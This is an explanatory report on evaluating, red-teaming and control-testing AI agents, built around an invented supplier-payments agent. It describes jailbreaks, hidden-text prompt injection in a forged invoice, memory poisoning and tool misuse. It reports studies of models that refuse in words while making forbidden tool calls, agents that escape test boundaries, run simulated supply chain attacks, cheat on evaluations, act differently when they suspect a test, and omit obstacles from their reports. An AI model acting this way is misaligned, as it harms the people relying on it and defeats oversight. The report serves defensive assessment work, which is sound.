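# Model Evaluation, Red Teaming and Evidence for Relying on Controls over AI Agents

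## Three questions about an AI agent that can act

Model evaluation, red teaming and control testing are three ways to gather evidence about AI agents, which are AI systems that act on someone's behalf. Model evaluation measures a model's behaviour on a defined set of tasks, and the result is usually a rate. Red teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or conditions that make a model or system fail. The term comes from military war games and reached AI through computer security. Control testing comes from accounting, where auditors check whether a company's safeguards over payments and records work. AI agents can send money, change records or run code, so a mistake may take effect before anyone sees it.

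### Agents, tool calls and attacks

A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can change things outside the conversation. (The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), uses the word more widely in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, for any program that receives information from its environment and takes self-directed actions towards a goal that someone else has set.)

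The model can act on a bank account or database only through tool calls, which are structured requests that outside software carries out or refuses. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the fields that a request for each tool must contain. When the model's output names a tool and fills in the fields, an ordinary program runs the matching code and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. This cycle repeats until the task ends.

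An AI agent receives tool output in the same stream of text as the developer's and user's instructions. NIST traces many weaknesses of these systems to this mixing and compares it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it.

A jailbreak happens when a user gets the model to break its rules. Prompt injection uses instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an e-mail, a web page or an attached invoice. The attacker is whoever planted the text, so the user may be innocent. In tool misuse, the agent causes harm using tools and permissions it is allowed to have. It is one of the ten agent risks listed by OWASP (2025), an open community of security practitioners. In the slide deck *Agentic Security*, the list's co-lead, John Sotiropoulos (2026), gives the example of a tool that accepts plain-language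 orders to clean out old items and send a summary. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old. Without violating policy at any step, the agent deletes the records and then sends the summary and the data outside the company.

These categories overlap. Jailbreak and prompt injection describe how an attacker manipulates an agent, while tool misuse describes what the agent does, so one incident can be both a prompt injection and tool misuse.

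People also disagree about how to separate jailbreaking from prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" used for what was really jailbreaking. Two months earlier, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a note on the previous edition of NIST's taxonomy, he had objected that the taxonomy wrongly classed jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The glossary of the 2025 edition classes a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack" and reserves "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party. That is closer to Willison's distinction, though a passage in the body of the same document still refers to injecting a jailbreak. NIST would call the hidden-text attack *indirect* prompt injection; below, "prompt injection" always means the indirect kind. The distinction matters in practice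 because the attacker is a different person. A company knows its own users and can discipline them, but it can't do that with a stranger who sends it a document.

### An invented payments agent

In this invented example, a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent opens invoices that arrive by e-mail and compares each with its purchase order and delivery record. If all three agree, the invoice counts as matched, and the agent requests payment with a tool call whose fields are the supplier, account number, amount and invoice number.

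The finance director has signed a statement that the agent may pay matched invoices from approved suppliers, up to €10,000 each and €50,000 a day, until 31 December. This is the agent's declared authority, meaning the written, checkable statement of who may have which action done, within what limits and until when. Releasing a bank transfer is the protected action, a named action with real effect that may happen only under stated conditions. Reading invoices and drafting requests are not protected, since the agent can get them wrong without any money leaving.

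Each limit rules out payments that the others would allow. A matched invoice for €12,000 is outside the authority whatever else happened that day. Six matched invoices for €9,000 each total €54,000, so the sixth is outside the authority even though it would be allowed on its own. Nobody can tell this from the sixth invoice alone. Any payment on 1 January is outside, even one that would have been routine the day before.

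All the attacks above can also happen to this agent. In a jailbreak, a clerk tells the agent that the director has waived the limit for a rush order, and the agent requests a transfer of €14,000. In a prompt injection, a forged invoice contains instructions, in white text on a white background, for any AI system reading it to send the money to another account. In tool misuse, a supplier writes "please clear everything open", and the agent pays five matched invoices of €9,600 each, weeks before they fall due. Each transfer is within the declared authority, but the €48,000 total leaves the company short of cash on payday.

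Having a person in the loop does not remove the problem. Sotiropoulos describes a case in which an attacker corrupts an entry in an assistant's stored memory. As a result, the assistant reports that a fraudulent supplier payment meets policy, and a finance employee approves it, relying on that report.

A control is a mechanism or procedure meant to prevent or detect an action outside declared authority. An enforcement point is the place outside the model where software or a person checks a proposed action and releases or refuses it. In the invented company, it is a small program that receives the agent's requests, compares them with the declared authority and passes those within it to the bank. A bypass path is any route to the protected action that does not pass through the enforcement point. The company might unknowingly have several, such as an old login to the bank's website saved on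 the agent's server or a folder of payment files that the bank collects every night.

### What form each answer takes

The company's directors, bank and insurer might all want to know whether the agent is safe, but that question is too vague to test. It can be divided into three questions, which are how the agent usually behaves, whether someone can make it misbehave, and whether a particular transfer could have gone out without authority. The answers differ in logical form, and a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

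An evaluation estimates a rate over chosen cases. Suppose the company's testers collect 400 invoices that the agent ought to refuse, run each one once, and count 6 requests for payment. The observed rate is 1.5%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out for jailbreaking what a number like this is an estimate of, and the scheme fits ordinary evaluations too. Someone has to fix a criterion for what counts as the behaviour, a distribution from which the cases come, and the conditions of the test. With *s* for the criterion, *D* for the distribution and *M* for the model under those conditions, the quantity is

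*p* = Pr over *x* drawn from *D* that *s*(*M*(*x*)) = 1

and 6 out of 400 is an estimate of *p*. With another *D*, *p* is another quantity. If the testers' invoices look little like the ones in the real mailbox, the estimate may be a perfectly good one of something the company has no use for. And no value of *p* settles whether the transfer that left last Tuesday was in order.

Red teaming can show that a failure exists, meaning that there is some *x* for which *s*(*M*(*x*)) = 1. One forged invoice that leads the agent to request a transfer to the thief's account is enough to show this, whether the red team needed three attempts or three thousand, though the number of attempts should greatly affect how worried the company is. A search that finds nothing doesn't show that no failure exists, because a better search might have found one.

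Control evidence supports a claim about every route to one action. In the example, the claim would be that throughout a stated period, no transfer left by any route unless the declared authority covered it. This claim is credible only if the list of routes is complete and each listed route either leads through a working enforcement point or is shut. Testing one route, however many times, does not show whether an unlisted route is controlled.

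That claim does not mention the model. It would still be true if the agent requested a hundred improper transfers a day, as long as none of them got out. Even if the agent had never made an improper request, that would not establish the claim, because improper transfers might still get out through a clerk's login that the agent never uses.

A single counterexample refutes a claim about every route, so a red team can disprove a control claim. If it gets an improper transfer out of the bank, the claim is false. If it only gets the agent to *request* one, it has shown that the model can fail but has not yet shown anything about the bank. Reports of attacks on agents are often unclear about which of these happened, and that is the first thing to look for in them.

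Falling attack success rates need similar care. An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two shares can differ widely for the same test, so a figure is of little use unless the reader knows which one it is. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its second key update, noted that success rates for prompt injection had been declining. This is good news about how models usually respond to known attacks, but a rate above zero means that some attacks still work, and the rate does not measure the risk from the old login saved on the server.

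The table sets the kinds of evidence side by side for the invented agent.

| Evidence | What it is about | A sentence it could support | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | One version of the model, with its settings, on chosen cases | "On invoices like these 400, the model wrongly requests payment about 1.5% of the time." | A new model or new instructions; real invoices unlike the test cases |
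| Red teaming | The model, or the whole system, under attack | "This hidden text makes the agent request a transfer to the wrong account." | Nothing, for the version attacked; a repair may stop this text from working on the next one |
| Control evidence | The deployed boundary around bank transfers, over a period | "From 1 January to 30 June, no transfer could leave by any route without authority." | One open route; after 30 June the sentence no longer applies |

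A change can affect the evidence about one object in the second column without affecting the evidence about another. If the company replaces the model in July, its evaluation results describe a model it no longer runs, but the evidence about the enforcement point may still hold, provided the check never depended on the model. If the company instead connects a second bank, the evaluation is as good as before, but the claim about every route is unsupported until someone examines the new connection.

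How much an evaluation should cover is disputed. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) reported after a December 2024 workshop on AI testing that most red teaming examines single models in isolation, which misses weaknesses that arise when a model interacts with other services. A red-teaming exercise also tests the model at only one point in time. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, argued in a comment to NIST that an evaluation should cover the AI system with all the tools and opportunities it could realistically be given. This is sound advice, and an evaluation of the payments agent should include its tools. But even an evaluation of the whole system measures only how often it behaves a certain way in the chosen cases.

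### How loosely people use the words

Much published work does not distinguish between these things. Participants in the CSET workshop, who came from universities, government and companies, generally agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods, in which the tester plays an opponent. Some practitioners, however, hold that it now includes safety tests in which nobody imitates an attacker. The participants knew of no established best practices. CSET found the distinction between red teaming and capability elicitation (testing to learn what a system can do) particularly unclear, with many people using the terms interchangeably. It also found that when a developer promises to red-team a model for safety, listeners take this as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards, a confusion that matters for anyone deciding whether to trust an agent.

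*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also describes a field with no consensus on scope, structure or assessment criteria, and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) calls red teaming a discipline without a coherent theoretical foundation. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at contract red-teaming firms described the work as simulated attack to detect technical risks, while other practitioners stressed catching harmful content in advance. NIST's definition is broad enough to cover both views, since it describes a structured effort to find flaws that "often" adopts adversarial methods.

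The relation between red teaming and evaluation is also unsettled. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a US executive order and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have made red teaming a key part of AI evaluation. Yet Chouldechova and colleagues cite Anthropic for the view that red teaming is a qualitative approach that can come before automated, quantitative evaluation. They also observe that automation has made the two harder to tell apart, because a program that runs thousands of stored attacks on a model and counts the successes looks much like a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a score.

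Apollo Research wrote its comment in answer to a NIST request of December 2023, partly because it saw few authoritative definitions. It proposed these:

- Evaluation is the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems. The properties include capabilities (what a system can do), propensities (how likely it is to do it across different settings) and alignment (how far it tends to act as people intend).
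- Red teaming is a type of evaluation that actively searches for a capability. It aims to show that the capability exists and makes no claim about how likely it is to appear in typical use.
- Benchmarking is a type of evaluation that aims to find how likely a behaviour is on a certain range of inputs.
- Auditing is the wider set of practices that contains evaluations along with checks on governance and compliance.

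The distinction between showing that something exists and finding how likely it is seems right, and the rest of this report keeps it but uses different labels. Here, "model evaluation" means roughly what Apollo Research calls benchmarking, and red teaming is a separate category rather than a type of model evaluation. When the name of an exercise doesn't match the form of its result, this report classifies it by the form of the result. For example, a red team that reports a 4% attack success rate has produced a rate, so the reader should ask which cases it covers, under which conditions, and who judged success.

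The remaining term, evidence for reliance, does not yet have a similar body of competing definitions. It comes from financial audit, where an auditor who has tested a company's control over payments and found that it worked may examine fewer individual payments. Reliance in this sense is a third party's decision to do less checking because a control has been shown to work. The term is not settled in AI, and neither NIST's glossary nor Apollo Research's list has an entry for it. An AI developer who writes that customers can "rely on" a model usually means only that the model performs well, which is a much weaker claim. The stricter meaning is the useful one for the invented company, because its auditor has to decide how many of the agent's transfers to trace back to an invoice by hand.

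## What a model evaluation measures

The auditor of the invented company has to know how the testers arrived at a figure such as 6 wrong payment requests in 400 before she can use it. The testers chose the cases, wrote the instructions, connected the tools, and decided how many times to run each case and what counted as a failure. Each of these choices can change the result, sometimes by more than the difference between a good model and a poor one.

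### From a task set to a rate

The testers start with a task set, here the 400 invoices that the agent ought to refuse. These invoices include duplicates, invoices above €10,000 and invoices whose account number doesn't match the supplier's record. If the agent is good at spotting duplicates and bad at spotting mismatched account numbers, the testers can raise or lower the overall rate by changing the proportions of each type. The auditor should therefore ask for the rate on each type as well as the overall rate.

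The testers then write a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before anything else, and give the model its tools. Test tools usually imitate the real ones so that a test has no real consequences, such as paying a forged invoice. The testers also decide how much computing the model may use on a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that raising this limit changes how capable an agent appears to be and which tasks it can solve.

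Language models generate text partly at random, so the same invoice can lead to a payment request on one run and a refusal on the next. Running each case several times shows how consistently the model handles that case, but not how it would handle a different invoice.

A scorer then decides whether the failure occurred in each run. The scorer can be a fixed rule, a person or another language model. A rule is enough for the payments agent, because it only has to check whether the agent sent a payment request for one of the 400 invoices. Other behaviour is harder to score, and an agent may score well in a way the testers did not intend. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and its staff read the transcripts by hand so that cheating does not inflate the published results.

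The scorer also has to check what an agent did before its final reply. The trade publication TechInformed describes AgentCanary, a test framework from June 2026 that puts agents in a working environment with inboxes, web pages and virtual financial accounts. AgentCanary scores an agent's full sequence of actions, because an agent can alter a record and then give a harmless final reply.

An evaluation produces a failure rate and a confidence interval. The payments agent's failure rate is 1.5%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 3.2%. If a rival model failed on 10 of the same 400 invoices, its rate would be 2.5%, but the company would have little reason to prefer the first model on that evidence.

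### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the company improves the system prompt, and the testers run 300 new invoices without a single wrong request. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the agent fails on each invoice with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

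(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*. With 300 trials it is 0.99%. An agent that wrongly requests payment on one such invoice in a hundred would still pass the test about one time in twenty. If the company receives 1,000 invoices a year that the agent ought to refuse, the agent could pass all 300 trials and still make ten wrong requests a year. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

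The bound means that an agent with a true rate above 1% would have been unlikely to pass, not that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%. The bound also depends on the trials being independent. If the testers ran 100 invoices three times each, and the agent does the same thing every time it sees the same invoice, they have only 100 independent observations and the bound is 3%. However many trials there were, the bound holds only for invoices like those tested, so 300 clean trials on typed invoices in English give no bound for scanned invoices in Polish.

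The same arithmetic applies when every attempt succeeds. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into a simulated company network built by AISI in all 12 of its attempts. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

### Refusing in words and calling the tool anyway

Developers have long tested whether a model refuses harmful requests in its written replies. In *Mind the GAP*, independent researchers Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) examined whether a model that refuses a request in writing also refrains from carrying it out. In February 2026 they tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model acted as an assistant in six fields (pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure), with four or five simulated tools in each.

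Each field had seven scenarios in which a user asks for something forbidden, most of them with a jailbreak, and two in which the request is legitimate. Each scenario ran three times under every combination of three system prompts, two phrasings of the request and three settings for software that monitors or blocks tool calls. Of the 17,496 planned runs, 76 ended in errors, leaving 17,420 datapoints.

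They scored words and actions separately. A run passes on actions if the model attempts no forbidden tool call. It passes on words if the final reply contains a refusal and none of the personal data the researchers planted in the tools. They call a run that passes on words but fails on actions a GAP case.

One of the three system prompts told the model to verify that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and to explain a refusal rather than proceed. Even with this prompt, there were 219 GAP cases, about 5% of the attack runs, and they occurred in all six models. In 167 of them, the model made exactly one forbidden call. Legal scenarios produced 108 of the 219, apparently because words like "privilege" and "confidentiality" reliably triggered a written refusal without stopping the call. GPT-5.2 had the worst result, under a prompt that encouraged tool use. It refused in words in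 266 runs, and in 211 of those (79.3%) it had also attempted the forbidden action. Claude's share under the same prompt was 7.2%.

The count of 219 probably overstates the problem because it includes runs in which the blocking software was on. In those runs, a model that tried a forbidden call, was blocked and then truthfully wrote that it could not help would score the same as one that refused and acted anyway. The published percentages imply about 1,000 GAP cases over all three prompts, and only 511 of them come from the two-thirds of attack runs without blocking. Some of the 511 may be cases in which the model looked at the data and then decided not to pass it on, since the final reply comes after the tool calls. The paper acknowledges this but responds that in a real system the query would already have reached the database.

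Still, 511 cases are enough to show that the behaviour exists. Testers of the payments agent therefore have to score the payment requests it sends. If they score its replies, "I can't pay this invoice without approval" counts as a success, even if the agent sent a payment request a second earlier.

### Models that avoid their tools

Most of Claude's large lead over the other models in the study disappears when runs without any tool call are excluded. The table gives the percentage of attack runs without a forbidden call under each prompt, followed by two figures for the neutral prompt alone.

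| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt | Runs with no tool call at all (neutral) | No forbidden call, among runs with at least one call (neutral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 74 | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 22 | 11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 21 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 7 | 14 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 19 | 14 |
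| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 14 | 11 |

A run without tool calls can't contain a forbidden call, so it always passes. If *z* is the share of runs without any call and *s* is the pass rate among the others, the headline score is *z* + (1 − *z*)*s*. For Claude under the neutral prompt, that is 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.24, or 80%. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude leads mainly because it avoids using tools, not because it judges better which calls to make.

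That conclusion goes somewhat too far. In most of these scenarios any call that fetched data was forbidden, so making no call was often the right response. Excluding the runs without calls therefore excludes many in which the model correctly declined. To tell good judgement from mere reluctance, an evaluation would need to check whether the same model uses its tools when the request is legitimate. The study included legitimate requests but used them only to count false alarms. The invented company can do better by testing 400 good invoices alongside the 400 bad ones, because an agent that never requests a payment would be useless but would still score perfectly on the bad ones.

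### What the wording of the prompt changes

Each model ran the same scenarios under three system prompts that differed only in a few sentences at the end. Across the prompts, the share of runs without a forbidden call varied by 21 percentage points for Claude and 57 for GPT-5.2, with the other models in between. Of the 18 comparisons between prompts, 16 remained statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when researchers make many comparisons.

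The prompt that urged models to call tools freely unexpectedly raised DeepSeek's score from 21% to 50%. This was again because the model avoided tools, with the share of its runs without any tool call rising from 7% to 35%. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why a model would use its tools less when told to use them more. A company that does not test a new prompt could easily misjudge its effect.

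OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model in September, describes a test much closer to the invented company's situation. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with e-mail, web browsing and sales software, gave them ambiguous instructions, and made sure that each task could also be done safely. Without further guidance, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant cases and GPT-6 Astra in 6.8%. OpenAI then added a confirmation policy to the instructions, which tells the model when to stop and get the user's approval, and the rates fell to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

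Astra looks more than five times as safe as Sol without the policy, but less than twice as safe with it. OpenAI includes the policy by default for its users. A company that writes its own instructions should find out which pair of rates is closer to its own case, or run the test itself. Even the lowest of the four rates is far too high for an agent that can access a bank account with nothing checking its actions, though the test cases were deliberately harder than normal work.

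### Attempts and leaks under enforcement

In a third of the runs in *Mind the GAP*, software checked each tool call and blocked the forbidden ones. This did not measurably reduce how often models attempted forbidden calls. No model's rate of attempts differed by more than 4.5 percentage points from its rate without monitoring, but the samples were too small to reliably detect differences below 10 to 13 points.

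This result was almost inevitable because the model had no information about the software until the software blocked a call, and by then the run had already counted as a failure. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model would behave differently if it had information about a control from the start.

With blocking, the models kept making forbidden calls but received less data, and leaks fell. The researchers counted how often a model made a forbidden call and then put the planted personal data in its reply. Under the neutral prompt, blocking cut this rate by 6 points for Claude and by up to 31 points for GLM.

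The imitation tools had no logins or permission checks and returned all their data whatever the model asked for, so all the study's figures measure what models attempted rather than what a real database would have released. The abstract's claim that models "execute" forbidden actions is therefore too strong.

The blocking software is the authors' own open-source library, and its rules also defined which calls were forbidden. If the rules missed a dangerous call, the software would have let it through and the scorer would have passed the run. The authors checked the scoring with 779 automated tests. Even so, 3.8% of all legitimate runs and 14.2% of DeepSeek's set off a rule. In one of these, DeepSeek had to look up a single setting but then requested the entire configuration as well.

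### Whether an agent stays within its scope

An agent can also do harm without any attacker or forbidden request, by doing things it has no permission to do to finish its task. Suppose the payments agent can't match an invoice because the delivery record is missing, so it finds a clerk's password and creates the record itself. The supplier may well be owed the money, but nobody gave the agent permission to write delivery records. Several evaluations from 2026 were meant to measure how often models overstep in this way, but their results conflict on which model is safer.

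OpenAI built a test with planted targets after its own agents escaped a cybersecurity test in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems. It used very hard hacking exercises in which the model has to find a hidden string of text, and planted a second copy in the infrastructure around the exercise, where the model was not supposed to look. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In its launch announcement, OpenAI gave 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra and presented the test as a reason to trust Astra with more work. But the system card states that a rate of zero on two planted targets does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

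AISI also tested Astra before its release and got the opposite ranking. In its simulation, a model faces a hard security exercise after earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. AISI tested whether the model would then carry out a supply chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The models could not reach any real system, and AISI had switched off the classifiers, which are separate filters meant to block hacking.

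| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions, no confirmation policy | 38.0% | 6.8% | OpenAI |
| Working around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% | OpenAI |
| Attacking a planted target outside the exercise | 55.4% | 0% | OpenAI |
| Completing a simulated supply chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% | Help Net Security |

Both rankings can be right, because each test draws its cases from a different distribution and a model can be careful in one kind of situation and reckless in another. These figures give little support to the idea that staying within scope is a single trait that a model has more or less of.

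Astra's weakness seems to lie in cases where its instructions don't explicitly rule out internet access. OpenAI's system card reports 60 supply chain attacks in 499 of AISI's runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and 2 in 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The first rate is 12%, well below 29.2%. The two rates presumably come from different sets of runs, so anyone who quotes either should say which set it comes from. Astra's reasoning often mentioned scope, and in 81% of runs it asked for permission. In 27% it went ahead although it had received only automated replies, some of which it had recognised as automated.

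Consistent with this, OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in simulated coding work to eagerness to finish and a habit of treating anything not expressly forbidden as allowed. The invented company's signed statement does not specify whether the agent may pay an invoice weeks early, so an agent with that habit would assume it may.

### Decisions that a rate can support

Such results are most clearly useful for deciding whether to release a model. In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. A test can support this kind of decision even if the rate it measures differs from the rate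 in real use, as long as it reliably shows that one version is worse than another, or worse than the developer will accept.

A company choosing between models is in a similar position, provided that both took the same test with the same prompt and tools.

Failure rates also help estimate how many improper requests a control will have to handle. Suppose the invented company receives 200 invoices a month that the agent ought to refuse. At a failure rate of 1.5%, the enforcement point will receive about three improper requests a month, or six or seven at the top of the interval. A person could investigate each of those. If the agent failed as often as Sol did without the confirmation policy, there would be 76 a month, and a reviewer would probably start to skim. These estimates assume that the invoices are typical of ordinary business. Someone who keeps rewriting an invoice until the agent accepts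 it can push the failure rate for that invoice far above the average.

Rates of this kind don't measure loss. A wrong request for €9,900 counts the same as one for €40, and the testers' 1.5% could all be large ones. The company also can't multiply the agent's failure rate by the control's failure rate to get the chance of a wrong payment, unless the two fail independently. If both rely on the same forged field in the supplier's record, they will tend to fail together.

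### When the model recognises the test

All this assumes that the agent behaves in a test as it would in deployment. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured failure rate will be too low.

The possible error depends on *r*, the measured failure rate, and *a*, the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test. If the model never fails when it suspects a test, its failure rate in the remaining runs is *r*/(1 − *a*). For the payments agent, with a measured rate of 1.5%, that would be 3% if it suspected a test in half the runs and 30% if it suspected one in 95% of them.

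Recent measurements of *a* are high. When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting it reported, and in 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5's reasoning did so in 27.7% of samples at the second-highest setting. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because awareness was so high and testing lasted only three days.

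The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. These measurements count only suspicion that a model writes down in its reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over what it writes there than Sol did. Models could therefore suspect they are being tested more often than the measurements show.

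Awareness can also raise a rate. A model that treats its whole environment as simulated may attack targets it would otherwise leave alone, and Help Net Security reports that AISI named this kind of awareness as the main limitation of its supply chain test. This does little to excuse such attacks, because in earlier incidents models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated and then acted on real systems.

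Making tests more realistic helps, but it is difficult. When AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed test environment in April 2026, the agent identified the institute and one of its staff despite the countermeasures. OpenAI based a test on real work, using 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last step, then had both Astra and Sol redo that step with simulated tools. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%).

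Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these runs, far less than in Apollo Research's tests but well above the 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra's advantage stayed about the same when OpenAI left out the runs in which either model showed awareness, so awareness written in the reasoning does not explain the advantage, though unwritten awareness still might.

The invented company could copy the method at modest cost by replaying last quarter's real invoices, with a few altered, against an imitation bank. These would be much harder to recognise as a test than 400 invoices made up in an afternoon.

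### When the version changes

A result can also go out of date within months. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports results for every model tested on the simulated network mentioned above. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Anyone who had relied on Sol's failures to judge what OpenAI's models could do would have been wrong by the next model. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and gave the network no human defenders, so the results do not predict what would happen to a well-guarded company.

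A new version of a model can get worse in one respect even if it performs about the same in most others. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. A payments agent with that fault might report an invoice as matched without mentioning that it never found the delivery record. A company that looked only at the overall score before switching models would miss the fault.

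The six models tested in *Mind the GAP* are also no longer current. The 79.3% figure is for GPT-5.2, and OpenAI had released several newer models by November. The study is still good evidence that testers must score words and actions separately, but its figures are a poor guide to how often the two differ in current models.

The same model name may refer to different versions. OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, and may differ from those it published at launch. The auditor should therefore ask which version the testers ran, when they ran it and with which system prompt, and compare the answers with what the company is running now.

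## What red teaming finds, and what a failed attack shows

The invented company's evaluation uses the same 400 invoices whatever the agent does. A red team chooses each new invoice after seeing what happened to the last one, and continues until an attack works or time runs out. This makes red teaming much better than a fixed test at finding failures. But when a red team finds no failures, the result is harder to interpret, because it depends on who was on the team, what they had access to and how long they tried.

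### From scope to retest

Before security testers begin, they agree on rules of engagement, a written statement of what they may attack, which methods they may use and when they must stop. NIST published a template for such rules in 2008. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an article from The AI Research Center (TAIRC), adapts the idea to AI and argues that the rules should start from the decision the test will inform. Otherwise the red team may produce a dramatic failure that nobody knows how to act on.

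The invented company is deciding whether to raise the agent's limit from €10,000 to €25,000 per invoice. The rules specify the model version, system prompt, tools and enforcement point that the testers will face. The testers may send anything to a test mailbox, but may not write to real suppliers or touch the live bank account. If they find a working password or see real money move, they stop and phone the head of IT.

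The rules also need a threat model, which describes the attacker the testers should imitate, including what he wants, knows and can reach. The company chooses a fraudster who has seen one of its real invoices and can e-mail new ones, but has no login. What the testers find or fail to find will then apply to outsiders of that kind, and the company would need a separate test for a dishonest clerk.

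Next, the testers map the agent's tools, permissions and connections. In *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen reports from its own agent tests that this step often shows the agent can do more than its product team intended.

Suppose the ninetieth forged invoice leads the agent to request a transfer to the testers' account. A model's output is partly random, so the testers send the same invoice to 20 fresh copies of the agent, and 7 of them request the transfer. The enforcement point blocks every request because the account isn't the approved supplier's. The testers have confirmed that this invoice can make the model request a wrong payment. No money has left the test bank, so they haven't disproved any claim about transfers.

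The testers keep the whole exchange, with versions, settings, tool calls and times, so that someone else can repeat it. As TAIRC points out, a screenshot alone is weak evidence because it may leave out earlier messages or retries.

The company now changes its software to remove invisible text from invoices before the agent reads them. In the retest, the team sends the old invoice again, then spends a few days trying new ones designed to get past the repair. It also sends some genuine invoices to check that the agent still pays them. The company would learn little from the old invoice alone, because another version of the trick might still work, but that invoice is worth keeping as a fixed test to rerun whenever the model or prompt changes.

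### Attacks on a model, a system and a network

Red teamers testing a model type into it directly and judge what it writes, including any tool call. A test of the whole system starts where a real attacker would, such as the invoice mailbox, and the attack succeeds only if the intended effect occurs, such as a transfer leaving the test bank. In this example, the attack must get through an e-mail filter, a program that opens attachments, the model and the enforcement point, so an attack that works on the model may fail at any of the other three.

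A system can also fail even if each part looks harmless when tested alone. ZwillGen warns that a convenience feature for reading files or installing a software package can become a general route into the system once an agent combines it with other tools. Someone who tested only the model would probably miss this.

Penetration testing is narrower and isn't specific to language models. Testers look for technical weaknesses in an agreed set of computers and exploit them to show that they are real. In the invented company, a penetration tester might find the old bank login saved on the agent's server without sending the model any messages. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, security red teams went beyond this kind of test after 2001. They now also deceive staff, try to enter buildings, and check whether the defenders notice an attack in progress.

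Unlike ordinary software, an agent may help its attacker. In some of ZwillGen's tests, the testers give the agent an objective, leave out some of the steps, block the obvious approach and watch whether it asks for help, stops or looks for another way. The firm repeatedly saw agents work out intermediate steps that nobody had requested. An attacker with modest skills may therefore get further against an agent than against a conventional program.

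### What a failed attack shows

Let *q*(*x*) be the chance that the agent fails when it receives the input *x*. An evaluation estimates the average of *q*(*x*) over some distribution of inputs. An attacker wants the input with the highest *q*(*x*), which can be close to 1 even when the average is close to 0.

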